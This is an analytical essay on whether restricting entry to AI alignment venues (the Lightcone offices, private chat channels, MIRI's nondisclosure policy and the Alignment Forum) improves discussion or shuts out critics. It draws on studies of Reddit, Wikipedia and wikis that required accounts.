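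Habryka criticized himself more harshly. He had felt strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and called giving in to it "probably a terrible mistake". He worried that founding the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy that had little to do with what he cared about. He had also begun to worry about being left out of some inner circle himself, though he was about as well connected as anyone in the field.

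This is unusually good evidence for critics of restricted admission, because the gatekeeper had nothing to gain by offering it. But the offices closed mainly because Habryka had lost confidence in the movement they served. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed in a fraud a few months earlier. Habryka also suspected that alignment researchers had helped to start the race to build powerful AI. A fair admission policy would not have addressed either problem. He even suspected that he was rationalising a more ordinary discomfort at watching his social world become professional.

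The offices also did less for collaboration than their founders had hoped. Pace thought few new projects had come out of them, except between people who already had a long history together. Before the closure he interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of good effects he hadn't known about. His public account describes his disappointment in detail but mentions these effects in only one sentence, without listing them.

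Habryka also reported another drawback: many alignment researchers had told him they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment and had better thoughts after getting away from it. He wasn't sure their work bore this out. But one would expect such difficulty if researchers who want a desk need the approval of people whose ideas they ought to be questioning.

The team later put its effort into Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, and explained under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* how it differs from the offices. Lighthaven has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, hosts large events for neighbouring communities and charges for most things. The team found that charging made people less sycophantic. Prices also exclude people, such as students with no money, but a stranger can find out the price and pay it without having to impress anyone.

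### Private channels and a public one

People usually join a private channel by being admitted to something else. Access to the offices, for example, came with access to their Slack, so nobody applied to the channel separately. Many fellowships and courses also add their participants and alumni to a private channel, so one admission decision determines who hears about jobs, drafts and housing for years afterwards. Members can ask a naive question, or say that a respected organisation is doing harm, and get an answer the same afternoon.

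Habryka's messages were candid. He told the Slack that he was only slightly better at judging the moral character of the leaders of Anthropic, a leading AI company, than that of FTX's leaders. He then published this on LessWrong, where anybody could dispute it, but the other members' replies mostly stayed on Slack. Readers therefore get the founders' side of the discussion at length, and would have to ask around to find out whether anyone had persuaded them to drop part of it.

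MIRI made a more complete record in late 2021, when it published long transcripts of conversations from a private server on Discord, a chat service. In them, Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and other researchers who disagreed with him about how hard alignment would be. The participants could talk for hours without interruption from an audience, and the audience could read it all afterwards. This compromise works well for an argument between a few people, but less well for a channel of several hundred, where everyone would have to agree to publication or know from the start that it was planned.

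By contrast, volunteers founded EleutherAI in 2020 on a Discord server that anyone could join. They hoped to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and they collected a large public set of training text and released several models. The founders argued that safety researchers outside the big companies couldn't study large models unless somebody gave them one. Strangers could read the technical discussion as it happened and offer to help, without applying or knowing anyone there.

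EleutherAI later became a non-profit with paid staff, and it works on safety as well as on building models. Its director, Stella Biderman, spoke at FAR.AI's Seoul workshop about research with Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the researchers removed material on biological weapons from a model's training data. According to the summary of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, retraining the model to recover the knowledge took more than ten times as much effort as undoing any other safeguard they compared. A project that began on an open chat server had produced work that the organisers of a selective workshop wanted to hear about. By then EleutherAI was a professional laboratory with partners, so the talk is little evidence of how well an open channel works for research, but it does count against the idea that serious people will gather only in closed spaces.

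OpenAI has run the OpenAI Forum since 2023 for experts in many fields, most of whom don't work on alignment. Anyone can join as a guest and watch talks live or recorded. Full members can also message each other, join discussions and receive invitations to gatherings at OpenAI's offices. Full membership requires an invitation from a member or staff, a completed profile, and expertise, which OpenAI defines to include lived experience and grassroots leadership. OpenAI checks identities and doesn't allow anonymous profiles.

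The OpenAI Forum has a generous guest tier, and its definition of expertise is more favorable to outsiders than the Alignment Forum's. The ban on anonymity keeps out spam and lets members judge who is talking to them. But a member who thinks OpenAI is behaving recklessly has to say so under their own name, on the company's site, to a membership that the company can change. The forum therefore seems well suited to collecting advice but not that kind of criticism.

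### Courses with an open reading list

Reading groups prepare newcomers for the other venues. LessWrong's moderators want newcomers to have done their reading, and the people who run the Alignment Forum want them to have impressed several members, but neither site has the staff to teach them. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit in London, has the staff to do this. Its best-known course began in Cambridge as AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum by Ngo. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Participants read articles and papers each week and discuss them in a small group with a facilitator.

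People apply for a place in a group, but anyone can read the curriculum online, and university societies have used it to run groups of their own. A closed workshop restricts access to both the material and the teaching, whereas the course limits only access to facilitators, whose time can't be copied as the curriculum can. People who don't get a place can form a group with friends, though they will miss a good facilitator's corrections and, perhaps more seriously, the people they would have met. Those who didn't get into MIRI's summer programme had no equivalent, because the programme consisted largely of time with MIRI's staff.

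An open reading list is also easier to criticise. If it leaves out a whole approach to alignment, researchers can notice and complain, as readers did about the Alignment Forum's own list for beginners. If a facilitator steers a private discussion away from that approach, outsiders have no record to criticise. But a popular course has an influence that a small workshop lacks, because hundreds of newcomers learn the subject from the same articles. Whoever picks those articles has some say over what the next generation of researchers takes for granted, even though nobody is excluded from the course.

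The newcomer's route to London suggests how these venues connect. A course or a degree helps a person get into a fellowship, the fellowship helps them get into a workshop, and at the workshop they meet somebody who recommends them for a job. One LessWrong user described an earlier version of this sequence, in which people wrote for LessWrong to have a chance at the Alignment Forum, and joined the forum to have a chance at MIRI. Each step is defensible, since organisers have few places and want some evidence about applicants. But an early acceptance also helps with later applications. If two equally able people apply for a fellowship and one gets in by luck, that person will have a better application for the workshop too, and after three or four steps the gap between them will look like a difference in merit.

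### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Closed meetings mostly keep conversations private and release the results. In November 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private as well. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, signed by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of what MIRI's researchers discovered would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release it, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit.

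MIRI described its work as "deconfusion", by which it meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Its most distinctive reason for secrecy was that nobody can tell in advance where such an insight will lead, which Soares illustrated with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This makes errors visible but doesn't make computers faster, and Soares thought that if alignment research produced ideas like that, MIRI should tell everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the development of the machine-learning systems that can. He thought that publishing alignment ideas of this second kind might, possibly five or ten years later, help someone build dangerous AI sooner.

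Soares thought this worry was already affecting how people worked. MIRI's researchers tended to flinch from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they often hadn't checked because it took so much effort. MIRI experimented with closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would leave without a long and irritating procedure, so they could explore ideas first and check them for danger later. The researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there.

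MIRI's remaining reasons were more practical. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders took time. Soares compared its current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism through hundreds of pages of experiments and diagrams before James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. He also thought researchers spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work will look to others. Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and the highest-rated comment was about this problem of focus.

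The evidence from the closed rooms is weak, because the researchers knew why MIRI had set them up, and feeling freer doesn't show that their ideas were better. The two main arguments also conflict a little. If hardly anybody in machine learning can use MIRI's work, publishing it does little harm as well as little good. Soares could answer that an idea may be useless now and dangerous in ten years. That is possible, but he conceded that the danger matters less if powerful AI is coming soon, since it would arrive before anyone had time to build on MIRI's ideas. He wasn't willing to bet on powerful AI coming soon in 2018, but it looks a good deal more likely after the progress since then.

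The practical reasons justify sharing work informally, but not keeping it secret. A researcher too busy to write a paper can post rough notes on a website and ignore the comments. Only the fear of helping dangerous AI justifies keeping those notes from the few outsiders who would read them.

MIRI made most of the objections itself. It expected more difficulty recruiting and assessing researchers, raising money and getting useful criticism from outsiders, and it would lose the chance to speed up other people's work. Keeping secrets would also create social and administrative burdens. Soares called these drawbacks substantial and thought MIRI would face most of them in full. He invited outside researchers with similar interests to get in touch or consider joining, though that offer is not much use to people MIRI wouldn't hire.

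Some drawbacks soon appeared. A researcher who handled admissions to MIRI's workshops for programmers took questions from the public, but warned that he couldn't answer many of those about his technical work because it was private. One programmer who worked with MIRI wrote that some of their projects didn't work in private because they needed much more outside feedback. The policy allowed exceptions, and when Hubinger joined the staff in 2019, he announced that his own research would remain public by default.

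Secrecy also undermined MIRI's good habit of publicly checking its own predictions. Scott Garrabrant, who led its research on the foundations of agency, had publicly predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas in 2018, on a scale where 1 meant limited and 3 meant modest. MIRI then published his scores for what it had achieved.

| Research area | Predicted | Achieved in published work |
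|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Models of a world that contains the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Delegating reliably to another agent | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts aligned with the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI's progress fell short of the prediction in three areas and exceeded it in none. But more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't say how much it would disclose. A donor couldn't tell from the scores whether MIRI had had a disappointing year or had made good progress in private. MIRI assured readers that it had made steady and significant progress on its new, unpublished research directions, though more slowly than it would have liked.

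In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly. By early 2024, MIRI was focusing mostly on persuading governments and the public that the danger was real, which can't be done in private.

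Plenty of open research fails too, and MIRI deserves credit for saying plainly that its own had failed. But outsiders were no better able than Soares to answer his question, and they had less information. MIRI announced that the approach hadn't worked but didn't give the technical details of what it had tried. If two other teams each spent a year on the same failed approach, a month of writing might have saved two years of work. Publishing could still be risky after a project fails, since an idea that is no use for alignment could make AI more capable. But that risk becomes harder to weigh, because the people who could judge whether the ideas are dangerous are mostly those who have already seen them.

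## Does restricting entry improve the discussion?

Restricting entry can raise the average quality of a forum's contributions even if nobody writes any better, as long as it keeps out a larger share of the bad contributions than of the good ones. An example with invented numbers shows how much readers can gain this way and what is lost.

Suppose people send a forum 1,000 contributions in a year, and 100 of them are useful. The entry restrictions let through 60% of the useful ones and 2% of the rest, so readers see 60 useful contributions and 18 others.

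| | Items | Useful items | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything people sent | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| What the gate lets through | 78 | 60 | 77% |
| What the gate stops | 922 | 40 | 4% |

A specialist with time for 78 items a year now finds 60 useful ones, instead of the eight or so they would have found by picking at random from all 1,000. Someone who would have read everything loses 40 useful items but gains some free time. Most researchers are more like the specialist, which helps explain why the researchers the LessWrong team consulted wanted a closed forum.

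But hardly anyone reads an open forum at random, because votes already push some posts up and others down. The gate's benefit looks much smaller when compared with a decent voting system instead of unsorted posts. If the 78 highest-scoring posts on the open site would have included 50 useful ones, the gate has given the specialist ten more useful posts, not 52 more.

A tiered space is supposed to recover the missing 40 by keeping them on the open site, where a member can find and promote them. However, only about one in 23 of the items left there is useful, so a member who opens 200 can expect to find about nine useful ones. If members don't open any, people who read only the restricted forum will never see the 40.

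The example also assumes that the gate doesn't affect what people write, which neither its defenders nor its critics believe. Researchers have measured how gates and growth affect contributors in other online communities, though most of those communities were larger and much less technical than the Alignment Forum.

### Communities that let everyone in

Many forums restrict entry because their regulars fear that newcomers will ruin the discussion, as Usenet's regulars believed had happened there. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Reddit, a site made up of many separate communities. Reddit's administrators kept a list of default communities and automatically subscribed every new user to them. Communities added to the list grew enormously. One had about 240,000 subscribers when it was added and more than three million a year later. Because the decision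 to add a community came from outside it, the researchers could treat the growth as a natural experiment.

The researchers analysed 45.7 million comments from ten such communities. They compared the year before each change with the six months around it and the year after that. The average comment's score fell by about a third of a point during the change, then rose to about 0.3 points above its starting level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the communities' topics didn't become more like those of the rest of Reddit. Scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when moderators deleted more than a tenth of the comments.

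The recovery in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment that pleases the same fraction of readers will score higher when more people read it. The voters had also changed, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that newcomers who liked the new material might have outvoted regulars who didn't. Scores also rose steadily in a community that had never been on the default list. The findings on complaints and topics are a bit more reassuring, although regulars who had left in disgust were no longer there to complain.

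The Reddit results apply only partly to alignment. The ten communities shared things like landscape photographs and personal anecdotes. Anyone can tell whether they enjoyed a photograph, but far fewer people can tell whether an argument about a trained system's goals is sound, and a wrong argument can be very persuasive. The researchers also warned that small or specialised communities might respond differently.

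The finding about attention probably does carry over to alignment forums. For each month, the researchers linked any two users who had commented on at least two of the same posts. In all ten communities, users concentrated their comments on a smaller share of the posts as the number of active users grew, and the change was steepest when a community was small. A growing alignment forum would have more good posts without replies even if every newcomer were excellent, because people mostly comment where others are already commenting.

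One of the ten communities, NoSleep, publishes horror stories. For *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill had already interviewed 12 of its members about how it coped when its subscribers doubled from 240,000 in less than a month. NoSleep had an unusual rule that commenters must treat every story as true, so even calling a post a "nice story" was an offence. Its dozen moderators enforced this strictly and used a private forum to agree on what to do. Ordinary members voted down comments that broke the rule until the site hid them. Software flagged obvious violations, showed people the rules as they were about to comment, and limited each writer to one story a day.

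NoSleep, the Reddit horror fiction forum, kept its character without invitation-only membership, which suggests that a forum can protect its culture without a closed list. Its daily posting limit resembles the limits LessWrong uses. But a NoSleep moderator can see at once when someone breaks the pretence that a story is true, while spotting a bad alignment argument takes expertise that fewer volunteers have.

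The strict rules also annoyed some experienced writers. The moderators barred stories about vampires and demons to push newcomers towards something believable, but these writers thought they could make such stories work. One former regular said he now contributed less because of the rules. He was the only former member among the 12, so the interviews could easily have missed other people the rules drove away. In a later blog post, *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, the NoSleep researchers wrote that the larger Reddit study suggested their findings generalise. That study does support their findings, but its data include NoSleep comments, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

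### Communities that became stricter

The number of people making at least five edits a month on Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began a long decline. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) examined whether the quality of newcomers had fallen or Wikipedia had become less welcoming to them.

The researchers and some Wikipedia volunteers read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The software hid the dates so that nostalgia wouldn't bias the readers against recent newcomers. The readers separated vandals and pranksters from people who were at least trying to help. The share of newcomers trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed roughly constant.

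Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these good newcomers to Wikipedia who had an edit reversed in their first session tripled, from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover. Good newcomers whose edits were reversed were less likely to stay.

The reversals can't directly explain most of the fall, though. Of every 1,000 good newcomers, Wikipedia kept 256 in the first period and 117 in the second, a loss of 139. About 121 more per 1,000 had an early edit reversed in the second period than in the first. If a quarter of those 121 would otherwise have stayed, and the reversals drove all of that quarter away, that accounts for only about 31 of the 139. Deleted articles and later rejections may account for some of the others. Halfaker and colleagues also found that newcomers became less likely each year to stay,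 for reasons their measures didn't capture.

The manner of rejection may also have mattered. Wikipedia editors had started using programs that let them approve or reverse a change with one click. In 2010, when a newcomer wrote to discuss a reversal, editors who had made it by hand replied 56% of the time, while those who had used Huggle, the fastest of the programs, replied 7% of the time. Good newcomers seemed much less likely to stay if an editor had used one of these programs to reject them, but that estimate was very imprecise and barely reached statistical significance.

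LessWrong now uses software to reject suspected AI writing and sends a standard notice, which is uncomfortably close to Wikipedia's experience, but the two sites are less alike in other ways. An encyclopedia with millions of articles needs tens of thousands of volunteers, while a research forum can do very well with a few hundred. A Wikipedia newcomer whose edit is rejected usually loses a few minutes' work, whereas a researcher may lose weeks' work but can publish it elsewhere. The study also measured who stayed, not whether the articles got worse. Earlier research had found that vandalism was staying visible for less and less time, so the tools were working at least partly as intended.

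Wikipedia's rules also became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005, and 24 of 348 in 2006. In 2011, people made only 16 proposals. Newer editors who tried to amend existing rules were more likely than veterans to have their changes reversed. Kiene and colleagues similarly worried that a community might find it hard to drop emergency measures once the emergency was over. A site can also keep old arrangements because nobody updates them, as the Alignment Forum's outdated guide suggests.

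### When 136 wikis asked people to log in

The best-designed of these studies examines a much milder restriction, requiring an account to contribute. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied wikis, websites that their readers can edit, hosted by the company Wikia. Most were about games, television and similar subjects. 136 of them had allowed people to edit without an account, then switched to requiring one.

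The researchers followed each wiki for eight weeks before and after the change. They fitted a separate trend to each one so that a wiki already in decline wouldn't make the new rule look bad. They then measured any sudden jump in the week of the change. The date of the change differed from wiki to wiki, so a holiday or other outside event is unlikely to explain the results. They counted an edit as bad if someone later reversed it completely.

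| Edits per week on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reversed | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Share kept | 93% | 98% | +5 points |

The wiki lost a third of its good edits under the new rule, although the rule would look like a success from the last row alone. Of the 242 edits a week that the rule deterred, only 34 would have been reversed, so the wiki lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided. The loss was 44% when the researchers counted words that survived later revisions, a measure that gives more weight to substantial contributions.

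People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, even though they only had to log in as usual. Hill and Shaw think that edits by passing strangers, including low-quality edits, had been giving regulars something to respond to. If this is also true of research forums, restricting entry could reduce contributions from the members it is meant to protect.

One reason for caution is that the wikis' administrators asked for the change, or at least agreed to it, and may have done so at an unusual moment, such as during a wave of vandalism. The researchers got similar results when they left out the administrators' own edits, but they had no comparison group of wikis that stayed open and didn't claim that their results applied to such wikis. The effect also varied a lot, and good edits increased on 50 of the wikis. Eight weeks is too short to show whether a calmer wiki gradually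 attracts better contributors.

The ratio of six good edits to one bad one almost certainly doesn't apply to alignment. On those wikis, 93% of edits were good to begin with, so nearly any obstacle would have stopped mostly good ones. In the invented forum above, 90% of contributions are bad, and the gate stops 22 of them for each useful one. LessWrong is probably somewhere in between. A bad wiki edit also takes seconds to undo, while a subtly mistaken research post can take up an expert's afternoon.

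The effect on regulars may apply more readily to researchers, since they also like having something to answer. Crossposting gives the Alignment Forum some protection from this effect that a private workshop or chat channel lacks.

### Evidence from alignment's own forums

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and four colleagues made an early attempt to measure alignment writing. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and compared them with papers on arXiv. They used a language model to convert each title and summary into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then sorted the texts into five groups.

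The most theoretical group, which the researchers called alignment foundations, appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum, while applied work was more common on arXiv. The theoretical group included most of the field's seminal work but had little connection with the applied groups, and the researchers described it as insular. It also had the most unequal authorship, with a few people writing a large share of the work. Across both sources, six people had each written more than 60 pieces.

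A critic of restricted entry would expect this, but much of it has a simpler explanation. MIRI had built the Alignment Forum's predecessor for this kind of theory, and its researchers kept writing about it when the new site opened. People doing applied work already had conferences to go to. The study is also dated, since it predates ChatGPT. *Researching Alignment Research* used about 28,000 LessWrong posts only as a baseline, so it doesn't show whether posts on the restricted site were any better than those on the open one.

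Comparing votes would prove very little about whether restricting entry improves the discussion. Alignment posts that reached the Alignment Forum almost certainly have higher average LessWrong karma than those that didn't. But members and administrators notice posts partly because they have done well on LessWrong, so high karma helps to cause promotion. Promotion then brings a post more readers, whose votes raise its karma further. Posts on which everyone has an opinion, such as one about a dispute over an AI company, also tend to collect more votes than specialised ones, such as one presenting a good theorem.

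The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of discussion quality. The Alignment Forum's figures for 2021 work out to about four and a half comments per post, but a long thread can mean that a post was important, wrong or just badly explained. Counting the comments that led an author to correct something would be more useful, but a person would have to read the threads, and outsiders' corrections would often appear only in the LessWrong copy.

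Citations also depend on the author's reputation, though they seem more objective because a researcher who cites something has at least some use for it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined standard tests of language model safety. Tests by prominent authors were more widely adopted, but their code was no better. Only 39% of all the tests ran without modification. Those whose code ran tended to receive more citations, so users paid some attention to quality, but they didn't reward code that was well written or easy to maintain. The researchers acknowledged that prominent people might do better work in other respects.

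Joining a forum could likewise make a person more prominent and therefore more cited, and the citations would then seem to confirm that the moderators chose well. Machine-learning researchers also tend to cite papers more than forum posts, so a post that changed how people think about a problem may have hardly any citations.

Even careful reviewers miss things that authors know. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared authors' rankings of their own submissions with the citations each paper received over the following 16 months. Among papers with similar review scores, those that their authors had ranked higher received significantly more citations, even excluding self-citations. The Alignment Forum's administrators could use this with little effort by asking anyone who submits several posts which one is best. It wouldn't help them judge a stranger who has written only one.

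User surveys could show whether people feel that the restrictions help. The survey of 34 invitees during the 2018 beta came too early for that, because its questions were mostly about what they wanted and expected. A new survey of members would have the same weakness as the NoSleep interviews, because the people most harmed by a restriction are the least likely to be there to answer. To be informative, it would have to reach people whose applications got no reply, people whose first post was rejected, and researchers who stopped writing on the forum.

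### The posts that nobody read

In April 2023, while LessWrong's moderators were tightening their rules, a user complained that medium-quality posts about AI often got lost in the noise. The user wanted a space between LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a sort of public scratchpad for longer alignment writing. They listed four recent posts that they thought had received too few votes and too little discussion, and said one of them deserved at least 35 points.

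Another user replied that they were skimming more and reading less by new authors because there had been so many poor posts lately. They expected good posts to do better once the general quality improved, whether or not those posts were on the Alignment Forum. Someone who had read one of the four posts said it was bad and its author didn't seem to know the basic arguments about AI risk. The user who had complained accepted this and crossed the post off the list.

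Four posts, one of them withdrawn, are too few to show how much good work goes unread, but the reply does explain how it happens. When there are too many bad posts, readers start choosing by author, and good newcomers are overlooked because of what other newcomers have written. The Reddit study would lead one to expect roughly the same.

The reply also makes a decent argument for some filtering on the open site. In the invented example, the gate left 922 items behind, 40 of them useful. Suppose LessWrong's moderators remove 600 of the bad ones and mistakenly remove five of the useful ones. That leaves 317 items, 35 of them useful. A member who opens 200 of these finds about 22 useful posts instead of nine. Five good writers lose their chance, but more newcomers reach the Alignment Forum. This works only if members look through the open site and the moderators' mistakes stay that rare.

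### Why a better forum doesn't prove that the gate works

Suppose experts rate a sample of posts without knowing where they came from, and give those on the Alignment Forum an average of 7 out of 10 and other alignment posts on LessWrong an average of 4. These numbers are invented, but a gap in that direction would be unsurprising. It wouldn't show whether restricting entry had improved the discussion.

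The three-point gap between the Alignment Forum and the open site doesn't show whether restricting entry improves posts, because the two groups of posts have different authors. If anyone could post on the Alignment Forum, its current members might have averaged 6.5, which would mean that restricting entry added half a point and differences between the authors account for the other 2.5. Or they might have averaged 7.5, because outsiders would have caught mistakes that members missed, which would mean that restricting entry made their work worse.

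Promotion makes the effect of restricting entry harder to measure. Members promote posts that they think are good, so if the experts in the blind test share the members' taste, they will prefer the promoted posts. That result would show only that people with similar training agree. Including some experts from outside the field would help, although they might mark down sound work because they don't know the background.

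A fairer test would compare contributions that were narrowly accepted with ones that were narrowly rejected. Suppose two administrators separately scored each outsider's submission out of 100 and accepted everything with an average of 60 or more. A post that scored 61 is hardly better than one that scored 59, and the order could easily have been reversed on another day. If people whose posts were narrowly accepted go on to write more and better work than people whose posts were narrowly rejected, acceptance is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity, and Hill and Shaw adapted the idea to the date each wiki changed its rule.

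The test would have to measure outcomes that are possible for both groups, such as whether the author was still writing about alignment a year later, whether anyone found a mistake in the post, and what experts thought of the author's next piece when they didn't know who wrote it. Alignment Forum karma wouldn't work, because a rejected post can't earn any.

The main difficulty is that too few authors fall near the threshold. If half of the narrowly accepted authors were still writing after a year, compared with a quarter of those narrowly rejected, that big difference could still fairly easily be luck with 20 authors in each group, but would be hard to dismiss with 100. In 2021 the team was getting one or two requests for promotion a month, and most of those wouldn't have been close to the threshold, so at that rate the test would take decades. Administrators would also have to resist raising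 a 59 to 60 for someone they liked. They could avoid this by tossing a coin for all the borderline cases, which would be fair as well as informative, though perhaps hard to explain to those rejected.

Even a perfect result would show only what acceptance does for borderline outsiders. It wouldn't show whether members write better because other people can't join in, which is the main argument for restricting entry. A test of that could compare members' work just before and after a rule change, as was done with the 136 wikis, but there is only one Alignment Forum. LessWrong's new rules of April 2023 came during a rush of newcomers, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two. The submission queue opened at a quieter time, in August 2021, but so few people seem to have noticed it that it may not have changed much.

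The LessWrong team could run a better experiment itself. For six months, the software could randomly pick half of new Alignment Forum posts and show every approved LessWrong comment beneath them. The other half would follow the usual rules. Outsiders' comments are already in the shared database, so the site would only have to display them. At the 2021 rate of about two posts a day, each half would have around 180 posts. If members commented less on the open half, or stopped replying to one another there, the researchers who wanted a closed forum would have been right that open comments put them off. If members commented as much as before and authors corrected more mistakes, the restriction on comments would be hard to defend. The comparison would not detect any members who found the open threads unbearable and left the site altogether, because they would be missing from both halves.

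## Do the restrictions shut out outside critics?

Peter Hase wanted to join the Alignment Forum because he shared its members' interest in making AI safe. An outside critic may think that those members are asking the wrong question, or that their worry about superhuman AI takes money and attention away from people harmed by existing software. Moderators can treat newcomers like Hase fairly and still misjudge critics, since they look partly for familiarity with ideas that a critic rejects. Counting the corrections authors make after reading outsiders' comments wouldn't reveal this problem, because authors correct only what they recognise as a mistake, and few will recognise one when a comment disputes the premise of their post.

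### How the field gathers people who agree

In 2024 the journal *First Monday* published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who had worked together at Princeton. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examine which social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain it. Ahmed explained in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that the team began in 2022 by looking at FTX's grant-making arm, the Future Fund. Many of the people they came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, some had studied philosophy, and they tended to have read the same few books.

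Ahmed said that people in the field post research on web forums without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly because they think the matter is urgent. To study career advice, the team looked at 80,000 Hours, a website that has a large job board and ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It recommended AI safety partly because hardly anyone worked on it. Ahmed thinks the field has since received so much money that this is no longer true.

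The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and takes a job at an AI company. The student then realises that the community behind these decisions is also shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI. Nobody is turned away in this story, but at each step the student meets more people who already agree. Ahmed also noticed that people seemed to want, above all, a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma. A group can become very uniform in this way without restricting access, and this one might have done so even if LessWrong had accepted every post. The researchers deliberately didn't study neighbouring groups, so they can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased software.

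Someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they drew three comments, none about whether the researchers were right. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't tell what the main point was. The poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

The moderators hadn't kept the study out, but nobody on the forum discussed it. Possible innocent explanations are that the text on the page described what the researchers had examined more than what they had concluded, that none of them was there to defend it, and that many LessWrong posts get no comments. Still, the lack of response is a little awkward for a community devoted to examining its own reasoning, since the study was about how it reasons. The study found more interested readers elsewhere, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* drew on the researchers'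 account of the culture behind AI policy.

### What the moderators ask of critics

LessWrong's moderators knew that filtering newcomers might also filter out dissent. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, they listed poor criticism among their unsolved problems. They admitted there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that groupthink was an obvious hazard. But they thought much of the criticism they received was badly thought out or repeated things the site had already discussed at great length.

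The moderators' draft notice for rejected writers began its list of common reasons with failing to acknowledge or build on the standard answers. One participant in the discussion asked them to distinguish this from challenging a basic assumption, so that newcomers wouldn't think the moderators were closed to such challenges. Someone who writes that people can just unplug a dangerous computer is repeating an objection that the regulars have spent hundreds of hours answering, and a moderator can reasonably send them a link. Another critic might offer a new reason to doubt that advanced AI systems will be "rational agents", one of the unsubstantiated claims that Transformer says LessWrong has endorsed. Many of the site's other arguments depend on that claim, so a good challenge to it would be very valuable.

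Another participant asked how critics could know that an argument was new if they didn't know the old ones. The participant said that a few dozen people who had started thinking about AI two weeks earlier showed up every day, each with a simple solution, and that it was reasonable to want some sign that a writer knew the basics.

Both had a point, but the distinction is hard to apply to someone who has read the standard answer and thinks it is wrong. Suppose a critic knows the usual reply to the unplugging objection, that a capable system would foresee the attempt and prevent it, but thinks this reply assumes abilities nobody has demonstrated. The critic's opening sentence will look just like a newcomer's, and a moderator who finds the standard answer convincing may conclude that the critic hasn't understood it. The critic can avoid this by first restating the answer in terms the regulars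 would accept, and the moderators recommended roughly that. They wrote that criticising the reasons for a common belief, and not just the belief, was one of the best ways to disagree and would probably earn upvotes.

Some people who arrived in 2023 accused LessWrong of "gish galloping", or overwhelming opponents with more arguments than they can answer. One moderator partly conceded this. Many arguments for an AI catastrophe are disjunctive, meaning that disaster could come by any of several routes, so refuting one leaves the others standing. If there were five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the total risk would be about 67%. Completely disproving one would lower the total only to 59%, so a critic could win that argument and still change few people's minds. The moderator still wanted such refutations, and would have been fairly excited about anyone who refuted individual claims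 in Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster.

The draft notice put the site's core readings at over half a million words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The moderators didn't plan to make everyone read all of it, but one of them thought it fair to reject a newcomer for a mistake the readings would have prevented. A newcomer would probably spend more than 33 hours learning any academic subject before writing about it. But a critic of astrology doesn't expect to have to master astrology before anyone will listen, and some outside critics see the Sequences in much the same way.

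A user who worked at a university found the discussion hilarious because LessWrong's members were upset when academics ignored them for lacking degrees and publications, yet now proposed to ignore newcomers who hadn't read LessWrong's own canon. The user said that the regulars routinely reinvented existing concepts, that newcomers who didn't know the canon would often know other useful things, and that the canon was long, scattered and partly out of date. A moderator replied that there were now too many newcomers for the regulars to explain the basics to.

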